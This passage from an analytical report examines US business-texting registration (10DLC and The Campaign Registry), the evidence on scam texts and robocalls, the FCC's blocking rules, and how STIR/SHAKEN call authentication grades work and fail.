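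The carriers also write the most important rules, which cover content, volume and surcharges, while TCR designs the forms and sets its own fees. Several private firms share the individual decisions. TCR checks the sender's identity, Aegis or WMC assigns the score, the texting company and its partner review the campaign, and each carrier can refuse it. Senders pay all of these firms, directly or through their texting company.

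Appeals are handled within the scheme, and nobody outside the industry routinely reviews the decisions. A brand that disputes its identity result pays TCR $11 and sends documents through its texting company. Appealing an Aegis score also costs $11, but TCR's price list has no appeal for a WMC score. A sender whose campaign fails review can revise it and pay for another review.

A sender who dislikes TCR has few ways around it. Senders who switch texting companies still have to use TCR, which charges 50 cents for each campaign they move. Sole proprietors cannot transfer their registration. Short codes and toll-free numbers fall outside 10DLC, but the same carriers control access to both, and Bandwidth's list shows almost identical surcharges for them. The newer RCS format may not be a way around TCR either, because TCR already sells a $75 vet that lets a brand create RCS campaigns and charges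 another $75 to verify the brand's logo.

No public body supervises TCR's daily work or approves its fees. The FCC's own 2018 ruling left the agency with little power over how carriers treat business texts. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice could bring an antitrust case, but the short-code litigation shows how slow and costly such cases can be. A review of a foreign takeover concerns national security and would not help a business that thinks its score is wrong. In practice only the carriers can discipline TCR, and they have little reason to bargain down its fees because senders pay them.

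## What registration did to unwanted and legitimate texts

Since texting companies began refusing unregistered senders in the summer of 2023, reported losses to text scams have grown faster than losses to fraud in general. If registration worked well, text scam losses should have fallen or at least grown more slowly. But the public figures mix registered business texts with texts from personal phones, foreign numbers and messaging apps, so it is impossible to tell from them how much fraud the registry prevented.

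### Losses, complaints and volumes

Americans lost $86 million in 2020 to scams that began with a text, according to *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on scam texts. NewsNation's *Text scams cost consumers $470M in 2024* puts losses in 2021 at $131 million and reports that the largest yearly jump came in 2022, when registration was still optional. Losses kept rising after Twilio blocked all unregistered texts at the end of August 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported losses of $470 million for 2024, and Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* gives the FTC's total for 2025 as $639 million.

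These are only the losses that people reported. The FTC cites a 2021 study in which 4.8 percent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit that handles consumer complaints. The totals also depend heavily on how much each victim loses. Fewer people reported text scams in 2024 than in 2020, but 11 percent of the reports mentioned a loss, up from 5 percent. Total reported losses rose more than fivefold, so the average loss among people who reported one must have at least doubled.

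So the rise in losses may have more to do with costlier scams than with more scam texts. One common type starts with a message that seems meant for someone else and develops over weeks into a fake romance or investment. This kind of scam needs few texts and can cost victims their savings. A registry could therefore reduce mass-produced scam texts while total losses kept rising.

Comparing text scams with other fraud helps separate the effect of registration from the general trend. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports a fivefold rise in all consumer fraud losses, while text-scam losses rose more than sevenfold between 2020 and 2025. In 2024, according to the FTC, text was the third most common way for scammers to reach people who reported fraud, behind email and phone calls. In 2025 it was the most common. Text scams also rose from 9.8 percent of the Better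 Business Bureau's reports in 2024 to 14.9 percent in 2025, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends*.

Text therefore gained ground on email, which has no comparable sender registry, in the second full year after Twilio's block. This is only weak evidence against the registry. Fake demands for unpaid road tolls helped raise reports of government impersonation by 40 percent in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), and many of those messages may have come from outside the registered channel. Text scams also accounted for only about 4 percent of the $15.9 billion in losses reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. ABC15 reported that people lost far more to scams that began on Facebook alone.

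Message counts are also hard to interpret. The surge in automated texts after 2021 comes from comparing a yearly average with a single month, December 2023, which falls in the holiday shopping season. The count also includes lawful texts, such as delivery notices, so it would rise if registration persuaded more honest businesses to text. The data end four months after Twilio's full block.

Annual complaints to the FCC about unwanted texts rose from 3,300 to 18,900 before the agency adopted its first rules on scam texts in March 2023. That number is tiny compared with the billions of texts sent, and it partly reflects how many people know they can complain. Carriers' totals of blocked texts would not show whether spam fell either, because they rise when a filter improves, when spammers send more, or when the filter stops more legitimate messages. The FCC's new blocking rules also arrived in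 the same year as Twilio's block, so either could have caused even a clear fall in spam.

### Scam messages posted on Reddit

Carriers do not release the content of texts, so researchers have looked for scam messages elsewhere. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, used screenshots that people had posted to four Reddit forums about scams between June 2020 and December 2025. They removed emails and irrelevant pictures, extracted the text with character-recognition software and joined messages from the same conversation, which left 175,430 scam exchanges. When two of the researchers each checked 100 images by hand, the software's text was more than 85 percent accurate.

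They divided the scams by the response the first message was meant to get. Click-based scams, such as fake parcel notices, are meant to get the recipient to open a link. Reply-based scams, such as fake job offers or "wrong number" greetings, are meant to start a conversation. Reply-based scams grew by almost 100 percent a year and click-based ones by 57 percent. More than half of the exchanges dated from 2025.

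These growth rates are rough. The 2020 data cover only part of the year, which makes later growth look faster, and some of the rates do not match the counts beside them. For example, reports of fake-job scams rose from 615 in 2020 to 9,145 in 2025, or about 72 percent a year, but the paper gives 52 percent.

The forums may also have gained users, and Lu and Butler accept that part of the increase may reflect more reporting. Reddit users are mostly young English speakers in the United States and Canada, and tend to post scams that are novel or striking. Lu and Butler could not separate ordinary texts from iMessage, WhatsApp and other apps, because people crop their screenshots and change their phones' colours. They also had no record of which senders had registered.

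The screenshots suggest that a registry of business senders doesn't cover much of the problem. About a fifth of the phone numbers in them came from outside the North American numbering system, most often from the Philippines, and 10DLC covers only American ten-digit numbers. Earlier research that Lu and Butler cite found that scammers sent one large family of fake parcel notices through iMessage, which bypasses the carriers' texting systems. A "wrong number" greeting can come from one person with one phone, so it need not look like bulk messaging.

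Reply-based scams rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as carriers were tightening registration. Scammers may have changed methods because bulk texting had become harder. ChatGPT also became widely available in the same period, and Lu and Butler suggest it may have made long scam conversations cheaper to run. The Reddit data fit either explanation, or both.

### Whether abuse moved to personal numbers

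Pritom and colleagues assert in their review of 119 papers that stricter rules for business texting pushed criminals towards person-to-person texting. Their only source for this is Nahapetyan, Prasad and colleagues' *On SMS Phishing Tactics and Infrastructure*, which was more cautious. *On SMS Phishing Tactics and Infrastructure* offered "circumstantial evidence" that vetting had closed the business route to criminals, and concluded that vetting had "likely" just moved the abuse to personal channels.

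Nahapetyan and colleagues studied public text gateways, websites that display every message sent to a set of shared phone numbers. People use them mainly to receive sign-up codes without giving their own number. Among more than 200 million messages from eleven gateways, the team identified 67,991 phishing texts. They also found 49,417 posts advertising bulk texting services, some of which the sellers repeated in Telegram groups about phishing. Some sellers openly offered to carry spam, so a criminal turned away by a registered texting company could find another supplier.

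The argument for displacement is that carriers watch business texts closely, while blocking texts between individual subscribers was, in the researchers' words, "virtually unheard of". Anyone with a large stock of scam messages therefore has a reason to make them look personal. The gateway data cannot show whether criminals acted on this incentive. The gateways often hide or garble the sender's number, so the researchers could not sort phishing texts by route or track a shift between routes.

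The dates are also a problem because the researchers stopped collecting messages in July 2023, the month Twilio began blocking a share of unregistered texts. Their data cover the period when senders could still avoid registration by paying a surcharge. They saw a spike in phishing after the FCC adopted its blocking rules in March 2023, but carriers did not have to comply yet, so the spike is weak evidence about the effect of the rules and even weaker evidence about registration.

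One of their own tests also casts some doubt on the claim that vetting had closed the business route. They wrote a text that imitated a parcel scam, with a harmless link, and sent it to phones on six carriers, once from a personal line and once through a business texting provider. Every copy arrived, and no carrier's system visited the link. The researchers concluded that the texting companies' own monitoring, not the carriers' filters, was the main deterrent. The test does not refute displacement, because a single message would not trigger the alarms that a campaign of thousands might, but it does show that the carriers' filters did not recognise a well-known scam script.

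The paper also has a potential conflict of interest. One author, Bradley Reaves, disclosed in-kind support from Bandwidth, a texting company that must put its customers through the vetting the paper calls onerous.

It is plausible that registration pushed spam from registered business numbers to other routes, but the evidence is thin. Carriers could test this without publishing anyone's messages. Subscribers can report spam by forwarding it to 7726, and the carrier can presumably see whether each reported text came from a registered business number, a personal line or abroad. Monthly totals for each route, from before and after August 2023, would show whether reports about registered numbers fell and those about personal numbers rose by a similar amount.

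### The Trump campaign's blocked texts

Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2020, anti-spam monitors blocked a mass text from Donald Trump's re-election campaign. Campaign officials needed five days to resolve the problem, according to The Intercept's *Progressive Groups Fight AT&T and T-Mobile’s New Texting Rules*. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T denied any partisan motive, but the episode unsettled Republican operatives.

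A presidential campaign had more influence than nearly any other sender and still lost five days in an election summer. Registration was not yet in force, so it was not to blame. Registration could help, because a carrier that already knows who a sender is has less reason to mistake its texts for spam. Twilio promised its customers this benefit.

### The 2021 protest over registration

Progressive groups saw registration as a new way to silence them. In a March 2021 letter, the NAACP, MoveOn, Planned Parenthood, the American Federation of Teachers and others asked the White House and Congress to intervene. They warned that the rules would "quash grassroots advocacy, labor union organizing, and progressive movement building".

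The most serious dispute was over consent. Campaigns relied on apps through which volunteers send texts one at a time to long lists of voters. In June 2020 the FCC ruled that such texting was different from autodialling, so federal law did not require the voters' prior consent. Less than a year later, the carriers' new rules did require it, in effect withdrawing a freedom the regulator had confirmed. Don Calloway, who ran a voting-rights fund, told The Intercept that his side could not possibly get consent from everyone it was texting, and argued for a clear way to opt out instead.

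The groups also distrusted the vetting scores. Fran Hutchins of the Equality Federation, which supports state-level LGBTQ organisations, feared that famous groups would score better than small ones regardless of how they behaved. Others pointed out that a former executive chair of Aegis, one of the vetting firms, had donated to Trump, though he appears to have left the firm in 2017. Aaron Alter of SignalWire, a company that supports this kind of texting, said that its 120 vetted clients had seen no political bias. That is mildly reassuring, but SignalWire's clients are not a random sample, and scores can be unfair in ways other than political bias.

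The uncertain timetable made matters worse. Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants, reported that AT&T had delayed the start of registration to 1 April, with fees starting in May and heavier filtering of texts from unregistered senders from June. One consultant called the rollout "chaotic". Groups that used Twilio eventually had more than two extra years to register.

The protest stayed on one side of politics, though Republican texting firms told the magazine that they would join a bipartisan effort if asked. Yoni Landau, who led a progressive texting company, doubted that a bipartisan effort was necessary, since Democrats then controlled the government. Landau also thought the carriers were targeting commercial and malicious spam and had not thought much about political texts. If so, the groups' problem was that the people writing the rules had no reason to consider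 them.

### The carriers' reply

CTIA answered that subscribers regard such messages as spam. It commissioned a Morning Consult poll in which 74 percent of Republicans and 67 percent of Democrats called political texts a nuisance or spam. By the end of September 2020, Republicans had sent 1.8 billion political texts and Democrats 902 million, according to the blocking app RoboKiller, and people in swing states often received more than five a day.

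The poll is good evidence that many people dislike political texts, but weaker evidence for the consent rule, because people may object to the total number of texts and still want messages from a group they support. Majority opinion is also an awkward test for political speech, since the least popular groups would be the first to lose access. But the groups wanted to keep texting people who had never asked to hear from them, and most subscribers probably wouldn't consider it a mistake to block those texts. Verizon's refusal in 2007 to carry NARAL's alerts to people who had signed up for them was much harder to defend.

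Whether the 2021 rules caused false blocking therefore depends on whether a lawful but unrequested text counts as legitimate. The FCC had treated such texts as legitimate under consent law, but the carriers did not treat them as legitimate on their networks. Senders who disagreed could lobby the carriers or ask members of Congress to do so, but there was no public hearing where they could argue their case.

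### How often filters stop wanted texts

Neither these disputes nor the studies of scam texts show how often carriers block ordinary texts from registered businesses. The closest evidence comes from tests of other filters. Timko and Rahman (2023), in *Commercial Anti-Smishing Tools and Their Comparative Effectiveness Against Modern Threats*, tested phone apps and bulk texting services on a small set of scam and harmless messages. Most of the apps failed to catch the scams. RoboKiller caught the most but also blocked a high share of the harmless texts, while Nomorobo caught many scams and blocked few harmless texts. Among the bulk texting services, SimpleTexting and Text-Em-All stopped more scams than Twilio.

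The test used only 20 scam texts, so the rankings may partly reflect luck. But the results on Twilio matter here because the registry depends on texting companies to vet and monitor the businesses they register. If these companies' defences vary this much, a fraudster can look for the company with the weakest, and an honest sender's chance of trouble depends partly on which company it chose.

Lu and Butler found a similar trade-off when they asked four AI models to label texts as scams or not. A model built for fraud detection wrongly flagged 60.2 percent of harmless messages. The most accurate model, LLaMA 3.3, wrongly flagged 0.5 percent and missed 6.9 percent of the scams. Carriers may use quite different methods, and the harmless messages were casual chats, which don't look much like business texts. But if carriers wrongly blocked 0.5 percent of legitimate texts, a retailer that sends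 5 million a month would lose 25,000, and a salon that sends 500 would lose two or three, perhaps without ever finding out.

Researchers could measure the real rate of false blocking with the method that Nahapetyan and colleagues used for their imitation scam. They would register several genuine businesses, send typical appointment reminders and delivery notices to test phones on every carrier, and count how many fail to arrive. Sending the same messages from unregistered numbers, through any company that still accepts them, would show whether registration reduces false blocking, as Twilio promised.

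### The FCC's rules on blocked texts

The rules the FCC adopted in March 2023 address both unwanted texts and mistaken blocking. Carriers must block texts from unassigned numbers, as well as from numbers that organisations use only to receive calls and numbers whose subscribers have asked for blocking. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC keeps no official list of these numbers, so each carrier compiles its own or uses another company's. The FCC requires only that the list be "reasonable", so two carriers may treat the same number differently.

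The same rules require each carrier to give senders a point of contact for questions about blocked texts, either directly or through the aggregator or contractor that does the blocking. A sender in the position of the Trump campaign in 2020 would at least know whom to ask. The requirement does not create an independent appeal, because the carrier or its contractor still decides whether the block was a mistake.

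Blocking by number can stop legitimate texts when a number changes hands. If a fraudster gives up a blocked number and a florist later receives it, the florist's texts will fail. The FCC therefore lets carriers check the national database of reassigned numbers to see whether a blocked number has since been disconnected. This helps only with numbers blocked on government orders, not with those that carriers block through their own filtering.

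The FCC declined to require text authentication, in which phone companies would digitally sign texts as they already sign calls. It found that the available methods were at an early stage and needed more study. The main argument for signing is that it would make abuse easier to trace. Investigators tracing an illegal text now depend heavily on complaints and on reports from phone companies, whereas a signed call carries a record of the company that vouched for it. The industry is working on an equivalent for texts.

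Nahapetyan and colleagues doubt that signing texts would help recipients much. A signature can confirm that a text came from the number displayed, but legitimate businesses rarely text from one consistent number, so confirming the number does little to help recipients judge whether the message is legitimate. TCR already knows which business registered each campaign, but the recipient usually sees only a ten-digit number.

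## Call authentication and its effect on robocalls

Phone companies already sign calls, a step the FCC declined to require for texts. Signing is meant to stop spoofing, which means showing a false number on the recipient's caller ID. A scammer may display a bank's number, or a local one that could belong to a neighbour. Some spoofing is harmless, as when a doctor calls from a personal phone and displays the clinic's number.

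The industry calls the system STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards, Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted Information Using Tokens, which internet engineers and telecoms trade bodies wrote. Unlike 10DLC registration, signing calls is required by law. Congress ordered it in the TRACED Act of 2019, and the FCC gave large companies until 30 June 2021 to start. Most smaller companies had until 2022 or 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

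### How a phone company signs a call

Suppose the pharmacy phones its customer about the prescription. Its phone company asks the customer's carrier to set up the call and attaches a small signed file to the request. The file contains the phone company's name, the pharmacy's number and a grade of A, B or C. This grade, called an attestation, reflects how well the phone company knows the caller and the caller's right to the number. Any companies in between pass the file along. The customer's carrier then checks that nobody has altered the number or the grade, using the phone company's public key, a published code that matches its secret signing key.

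The carrier feeds the result into its analytics software, which can let the phone ring normally, add a warning such as "Spam Likely" or block the call. Calls with an A are more likely to go through. An industry board decides which companies may sign calls.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals for stricter rules, explains when each grade applies.

| Grade | What the signing company must know | How the pharmacy's call could get it |
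|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | The pharmacy calls through the company that assigned its number |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The pharmacy got its number from one company and calls through another |
| C | It cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A call centre abroad phones for the pharmacy, and the company that brings the call into the country signs it |

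Call authentication uses only a call's routing data, so even an A-level attestation does not show why someone is calling or whether the call is a scam. A fraudster who rents a number under a real company's name can receive an accurate A.

The customer's carrier can confirm that the signature is genuine, but it has to trust the signing company about the grade. The technical standard leaves it to that company's own "service provider policy" to determine what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and warns only that a careless company may damage its reputation. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), a paper proposing a rival system, described the grade as the signing company's "word of mouth".

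### Where signatures get lost

The signed file can travel only over internet-based networks, not over the older telephone equipment that many small carriers still use. A call that passes through any of this equipment loses its signature, even if the caller's and recipient's carriers both have modern systems.

The software company TransNexus counts the signed calls that reach hundreds of phone companies using its products. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) reports that 42.7 percent of calls arrived with a signature and 27.8 percent with an A. The signed share was 44.4 percent in December, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. TransNexus attributes the decline to older links, because the number of companies authorised to sign has been growing while the signed share falls. But the number of companies it saw signing calls fell by 13.5 percent in March, so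 some may have stopped signing.

The Congressional Research Service says about 45 percent of calls are "fully signed", its term for grade A. TransNexus reports a similar figure for calls with any grade, so the Service may have counted all signed calls.

Calls between large carriers are signed far more often than calls between small ones. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) gives figures from Transaction Network Services (TNS), a company that sells call analytics. In 2025, 85 percent of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed, and 93 percent of those signed calls had an A. Between smaller carriers, 17.5 percent was signed. TNS sells a service that moves small carriers onto internet-based equipment, so it has a reason to publicise the gap. But the Congressional Research Service reports a similar pattern. Only about a fifth of calls from the smaller companies it describes travel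 over internet-based networks.

The gap affects honest callers as well as scammers. If the pharmacy is in a rural town whose phone company can't afford new equipment, its calls arrive unsigned and are more likely to get a warning label. The pharmacy may have no other local phone company to switch to.

Engineers have proposed sending the signed file separately over the internet while the call takes the old route, as *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes. The FCC has also proposed barring phone companies from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks. That would make it harder for a careless company to skip signing but would not restore signatures lost on older equipment.

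### Five years of calls to decoy phone lines

Researchers at North Carolina State University measure robocalls with "honeypots", unused phone lines kept only to receive unwanted calls. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) analyses just over 10 million calls that one such system, the Robocall Observatory, received between April 2019 and May 2024. The team's earlier study, *Who's Calling?* (Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, 2020), used up to 66,606 lines.

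The Observatory answers some calls, plays a recording of "Hello" and records the caller for up to a minute. Software grouped recordings with nearly identical audio into 43,822 campaigns. The researchers also had five months of data from RRAPTOR, a commercial honeypot that plays several prompts to keep the caller talking. RRAPTOR captured far more detail, because many robocalls now end if nobody responds.

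Prasad and colleagues concluded that robocalls had fallen by 25 to 50 percent, but that they could not attribute the fall to any single cause. Their totals support the upper end of that range. The Observatory received about 7,200 calls a day before November 2021 and about 3,450 a day afterwards. However, the straight line they fitted to the monthly counts drops by only 127 calls a month, or about 5 percent over the whole period, and explains less than a quarter of the variation. Calls to the Observatory's lines very probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

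The timing fits the start of mandatory signing in mid-2021. But in the same years the FCC allowed or required carriers to block more calls, and investigators became faster at tracing illegal ones. Robocallers may also have learned to avoid lines that answer "Hello" and then go silent. Complaints to the FTC barely changed over the period, and the money people reported losing rose between 2022 and 2023.

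The Observatory began recording signatures on 1 November 2021 and received 3.2 million calls after that date. The table shows the percentage of calls with each grade.

| | Observatory, November 2021 to May 2024 | Observatory, 2024 only | RRAPTOR, January to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.4 | 51.2 | 44.3 |
| B | 21.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| C | 9.5 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Unsigned | 38.5 | 20.7 | 18.4 |

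By 2024, about half of the calls the Observatory received had an A-level attestation. TransNexus found a smaller share among all calls in March 2026, but the comparison is rough because the Observatory's lines are internet-based and lose fewer signatures. Either way, an A-level attestation is weak evidence that the recipient wants the call.

### Why an unwanted call can deserve an A

An A-level attestation means that the signing company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, so it can be correct even on a call that nobody asked for. This weakens the argument in Commsrisk's *Academics Find Reduction in US Robocalls but Spammers Have Adapted to STIR/SHAKEN*, which treats these figures as an embarrassment for the system because so many unsolicited calls came from numbers that were supposed to be safe.

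Many of the callers were probably acting lawfully. The recordings often included a callback number, and the researchers found 481 that stayed in use for more than a year. Campaigns that last this long include school closures, weather alerts, pharmacy notices and legal telemarketing. Some calls were meant for a line's previous owner. Commsrisk itself notes that Americans tolerate more unsolicited calls than people in some other countries, so some of the calls the honeypots received were ordinary American marketing.

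A criminal's call can correctly receive an A attestation. Prasad and colleagues observed that robocallers had responded to call signing by using real numbers in bulk, and that phone companies then signed the calls. The FCC (2025) made a similar point that December, when it tightened its rules on access to phone numbers. It said bad actors were getting around the system by using internet phone companies with direct access to numbers. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the agency voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American numbers.

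Robocallers can also get an A by using SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls through them, so the calls start inside a carrier's own network. The carrier knows which account each SIM card belongs to, so the weak point is arguably the check it made when it sold the card, though TNS presents this as a failure of the grades.

Signing still restricts these callers. A scammer who must use a real number can't display a bank's number, and investigators can use the signed file to identify which company to ask about the call. But numbers are cheap to replace. Over nearly three years, the Observatory received 4.4 million calls from 1.9 million different numbers, an average of just over two calls per number.

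### Grades that were plainly wrong

Other A grades were clearly mistakes or lies, because the caller had no right to the number. In the best-known case, the FCC found in 2024 that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance about the numbers. It agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and to check its customers more thoroughly.

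The FCC's May 2026 proposal cites broader evidence, mostly from companies and trade groups with an interest in the outcome. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. An A on such a call must be wrong, since the number doesn't belong to the caller. A B is harder to judge, because a provider can give one without confirming the caller's right to use the number.

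TNS found that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, while the other carriers gave an A to 57 percent of theirs. This is probably the best evidence in the proposal, because nobody can have a verified right to an invalid number. It also suggests that wrong grades are mainly a problem among smaller companies, although 8 percent is high for carriers with large compliance departments.

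Some of the more striking figures are weaker evidence that calls were graded wrongly. Numeracle, which sells identity checks for business callers, told the FCC that 48 percent of illegal calls had an A. TransNexus reported that the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 89.8 percent of the calls they signed in March 2026. Many of those grades may be wrong, but some may have gone to callers who rented their numbers properly and then broke the law.

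Illegal calls may also be concentrated in a few companies. ZipDX, which supplied data for the 2024 study, told the FCC that 25 phone companies accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 companies for 90 percent. The FCC's database of phone companies lists 10,872. If ZipDX's sample is representative, removing a few dozen companies would reduce illegal calls more than making thousands of small ones sign every call.

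The FCC believes that wrong grades come mainly from companies that willingly serve robocallers. It also blames vague standards. Companies often sign calls for customers whose numbers came from another company, or for resellers whose own customers they have never met, and the industry disagrees about what the signer must check. Numeracle argued that phone companies cannot be trusted to police callers because their income depends on traffic volume.

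The proposal would write the three grades into federal rules and specify acceptable ways to verify a customer's right to a number. A signer that assigned the number itself would qualify automatically. Other signers could rely on a digital certificate that the caller obtained from the company that assigned the number. Before giving an A or a B, a signer would have to meet the FCC's know-your-customer rules.

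The FCC is separately considering whether phone companies should collect every new or renewing customer's name, address, government ID number and a second phone number. Bode (2026) reported in August that 16 groups objected on privacy grounds. Bode, a persistent critic of the FCC, argues that the plan would threaten prepaid phones that people buy without giving a name. Scammers who can afford false papers might cope better with the requirement than people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone hiding from an abusive partner.

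### What happened when the FTC went after gateway companies

The 2024 study contains more encouraging evidence about enforcement. The FTC's Project Point of No Entry targeted gateway companies, which bring foreign calls into the American network. Prasad and colleagues extracted 1,353 traced calls from 31 of the project's enforcement letters. Tracing is slow because each company knows only which company handed it the call, so an industry group has to work backwards along the chain, asking each company in turn.

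The researchers compared the audio of the traced calls with the Observatory's recordings. Campaigns named in the letters accounted for 5.5 percent of the Observatory's grouped calls, a large share for 31 letters. About 99 percent of these campaigns then stopped. The Observatory had recorded 1,925 matching campaigns, of which eight were active in 2024.

Some of the targeted campaigns might have stopped anyway. More than half of the callback numbers in the Observatory's recordings lasted less than a day, so many robocall operations are brief, and the study did not compare the targeted campaigns with similar ones that the FTC had left alone. The FTC seems to have chosen long-running campaigns, though. The Observatory's system may also have missed some campaigns that continued, since RRAPTOR recorded 94 matching campaigns in 2024.

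Of the 101 targeted campaigns that reached the Observatory, 96 called its lines before the earliest call in the FTC's files, by an average of 387 days. The letters came even later, so the campaigns had usually been running for well over a year before anyone acted. The campaigns that survived had spread their calls across several phone companies. One campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten companies.

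Signing could shorten this delay by sparing investigators much of the tracing, but only if someone acts on the signature. The FTC got results by threatening the companies that carried the calls, which a grade alone does not do.

### Robocall volumes since 2021

National totals usually come from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app and estimates how many robocalls Americans receive each month. Its totals include lawful calls that people often welcome, such as payment reminders. In January 2026, nearly 2.2 billion of about 3.9 billion robocalls were scams or telemarketing, according to Telecompetitor (2026).

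Americans received 4.6 billion robocalls in February 2021, according to *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels* (Morris, 2021). The total for February 2026 was just over 3.8 billion, about 17 percent lower, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026). Most of the drop came in the last year. The 2026 total was 14 percent lower than a year earlier, which implies about 4.4 billion calls in February 2025. The February total therefore fell by only about 4 percent in the previous four years, when phone companies were adopting signing.

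Monthly robocalls fell to a low of just under 3.8 billion in October 2025 (YouMail, *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025*, 2025) but have since risen. The Congressional Research Service puts the April 2026 total at 4.2 billion, or about 13 for every American, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported 4.35 billion for July, the highest monthly total in a year. Over the twelve months to July, people received 48.7 billion robocalls, the lowest twelve-month total since September 2022. Robocalls are thus roughly as common as they were in 2022, before most of the smaller companies had to sign their calls.

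The Congressional Research Service reports that signing is credited with a fall of about 11 percent in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but that its effect on total robocalls is hard to pinpoint because volumes vary so much. The YouMail figures support that caution more than they support the 11 percent estimate. They are also hard to reconcile with the honeypot study, in which calls to the Observatory fell by half. One possible explanation is that illegal calls fell while lawful reminders increased. The Observatory's unused lines would receive few reminders, so its count would mostly miss the increase.

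The staggered deadlines allow a better test of the effect. If signing reduced robocalls, those that started on large companies' networks should have fallen first. Phone companies and investigators have records of where many suspicious calls began, and could publish yearly totals for each group of companies without naming customers.

Fewer calls would not necessarily mean less harm. Victims of scam calls lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), which cites the *Detroit Free Press*.

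### "Spam Likely" labels

Carriers' analytics software looks for patterns like many calls from one number in a short time, or many calls that nobody answers. A school that phones 2,000 parents about a closure fits both patterns. The call's authentication grade is only one of several clues the software uses, so a school with an A may still get a warning label, and a careful scammer may avoid one.

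The FCC acknowledges that wrong grades contribute to inaccurate blocking and labelling, as undeserved A grades make scams look more trustworthy. Low grades can also hurt callers who did nothing wrong. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C and that carriers may then block them or mark them as spam. An interpreter speaks on the deaf person's behalf, so the phone company that signs the call may know little about who is calling.

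Outsiders can't easily find out how often labels are wrong. Prasad and colleagues say that carriers must label calls with little context, which makes accuracy difficult or impossible to evaluate, and that industry reports use methods nobody else can inspect. Researchers could test the labels much as they could test text blocking, by placing genuine reminder calls and recording what appears on the screen.

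The study does show the limits of one ingredient, lists of numbers with a bad history. A list of every number in the FTC's complaints would have stopped at most 21.1 percent of calls to the Observatory and 12.1 percent of calls to RRAPTOR. Even a list built from a honeypot's own earlier calls would have stopped only 42.6 percent at the Observatory and 55.3 percent at RRAPTOR, because robocallers change numbers too quickly. Labels also have no effect on messages left directly in voicemail, which the researchers found in 362 campaigns, because the phone never rings and the recipient never sees a warning.

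The FCC gives callers some protection against mistaken blocking. A carrier that blocks calls because of its analytics must publish a contact for complaints, investigate them for free and stop blocking a number if it finds it made a mistake. As with blocked texts, though, the carrier itself decides whether it made one. It must also return a code that tells the caller's phone company about the block. Carriers must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from government emergency numbers.

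The protections are also weaker when a call is labeled rather than blocked. A call labeled "Spam Likely" still goes through, so the caller receives no code. The pharmacy may notice only that fewer people answer, and may blame customers' habits.

In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC asked whether it should prohibit carriers from blocking or labelling calls graded A. The ban would protect honest callers and make an accurate grade more valuable to them. It would also have protected half of the unsolicited calls that reached the Observatory in 2024. A robocaller would gain much more from a false A than it does now, so the ban would be safe only after the FCC had made the grades reliable.

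In September 2026 the agency published guides to turning on the blocking tools that phones and carriers offer, according to WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026). Wider use of those tools will probably stop more scams, but also more legitimate calls, such as pharmacy reminders.

### Paying to show a name

Businesses that want customers to answer their calls can buy branded calling, which displays the caller's name and sometimes a logo or the reason for the call. The service addresses a weakness of signing. The FCC observed in October 2025 that authentication can reveal whether a number is fake but often does not tell people who is calling.

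Some phones already show a "verified" mark beside calls with an A, which recipients could easily take to mean that the caller is honest. The FCC therefore proposed requiring carriers that pass on this mark to also display the caller's verified name. TNS replied that the agency must first deal with undeserved A grades. Otherwise a scammer with an A could get a false name displayed as verified, which would be worse than showing only the number.

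Companies that sell branded calling may also have a conflict of interest. First Orion, Hiya and TNS all sell it, and the three largest carriers have used their analytics to label calls. If a pharmacy's calls appear as "Spam Likely", the company behind the label can sell it a product that makes customers more willing to answer. These companies earn more from branded calling if businesses worry about labels, so they may have less reason to make mistakes easy to correct. However, they also let businesses register their numbers for free, which partly answers the objection.

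Nothing suggests that the companies that label calls mislabel them to win customers. A company whose labels were very inaccurate might lose its contract with a carrier, and people would stop trusting the warnings. But a business that suspects its calls were labeled unfairly can't check, because the companies keep their methods private. Kaleyra's ownership of The Campaign Registry creates a similar problem in texting.

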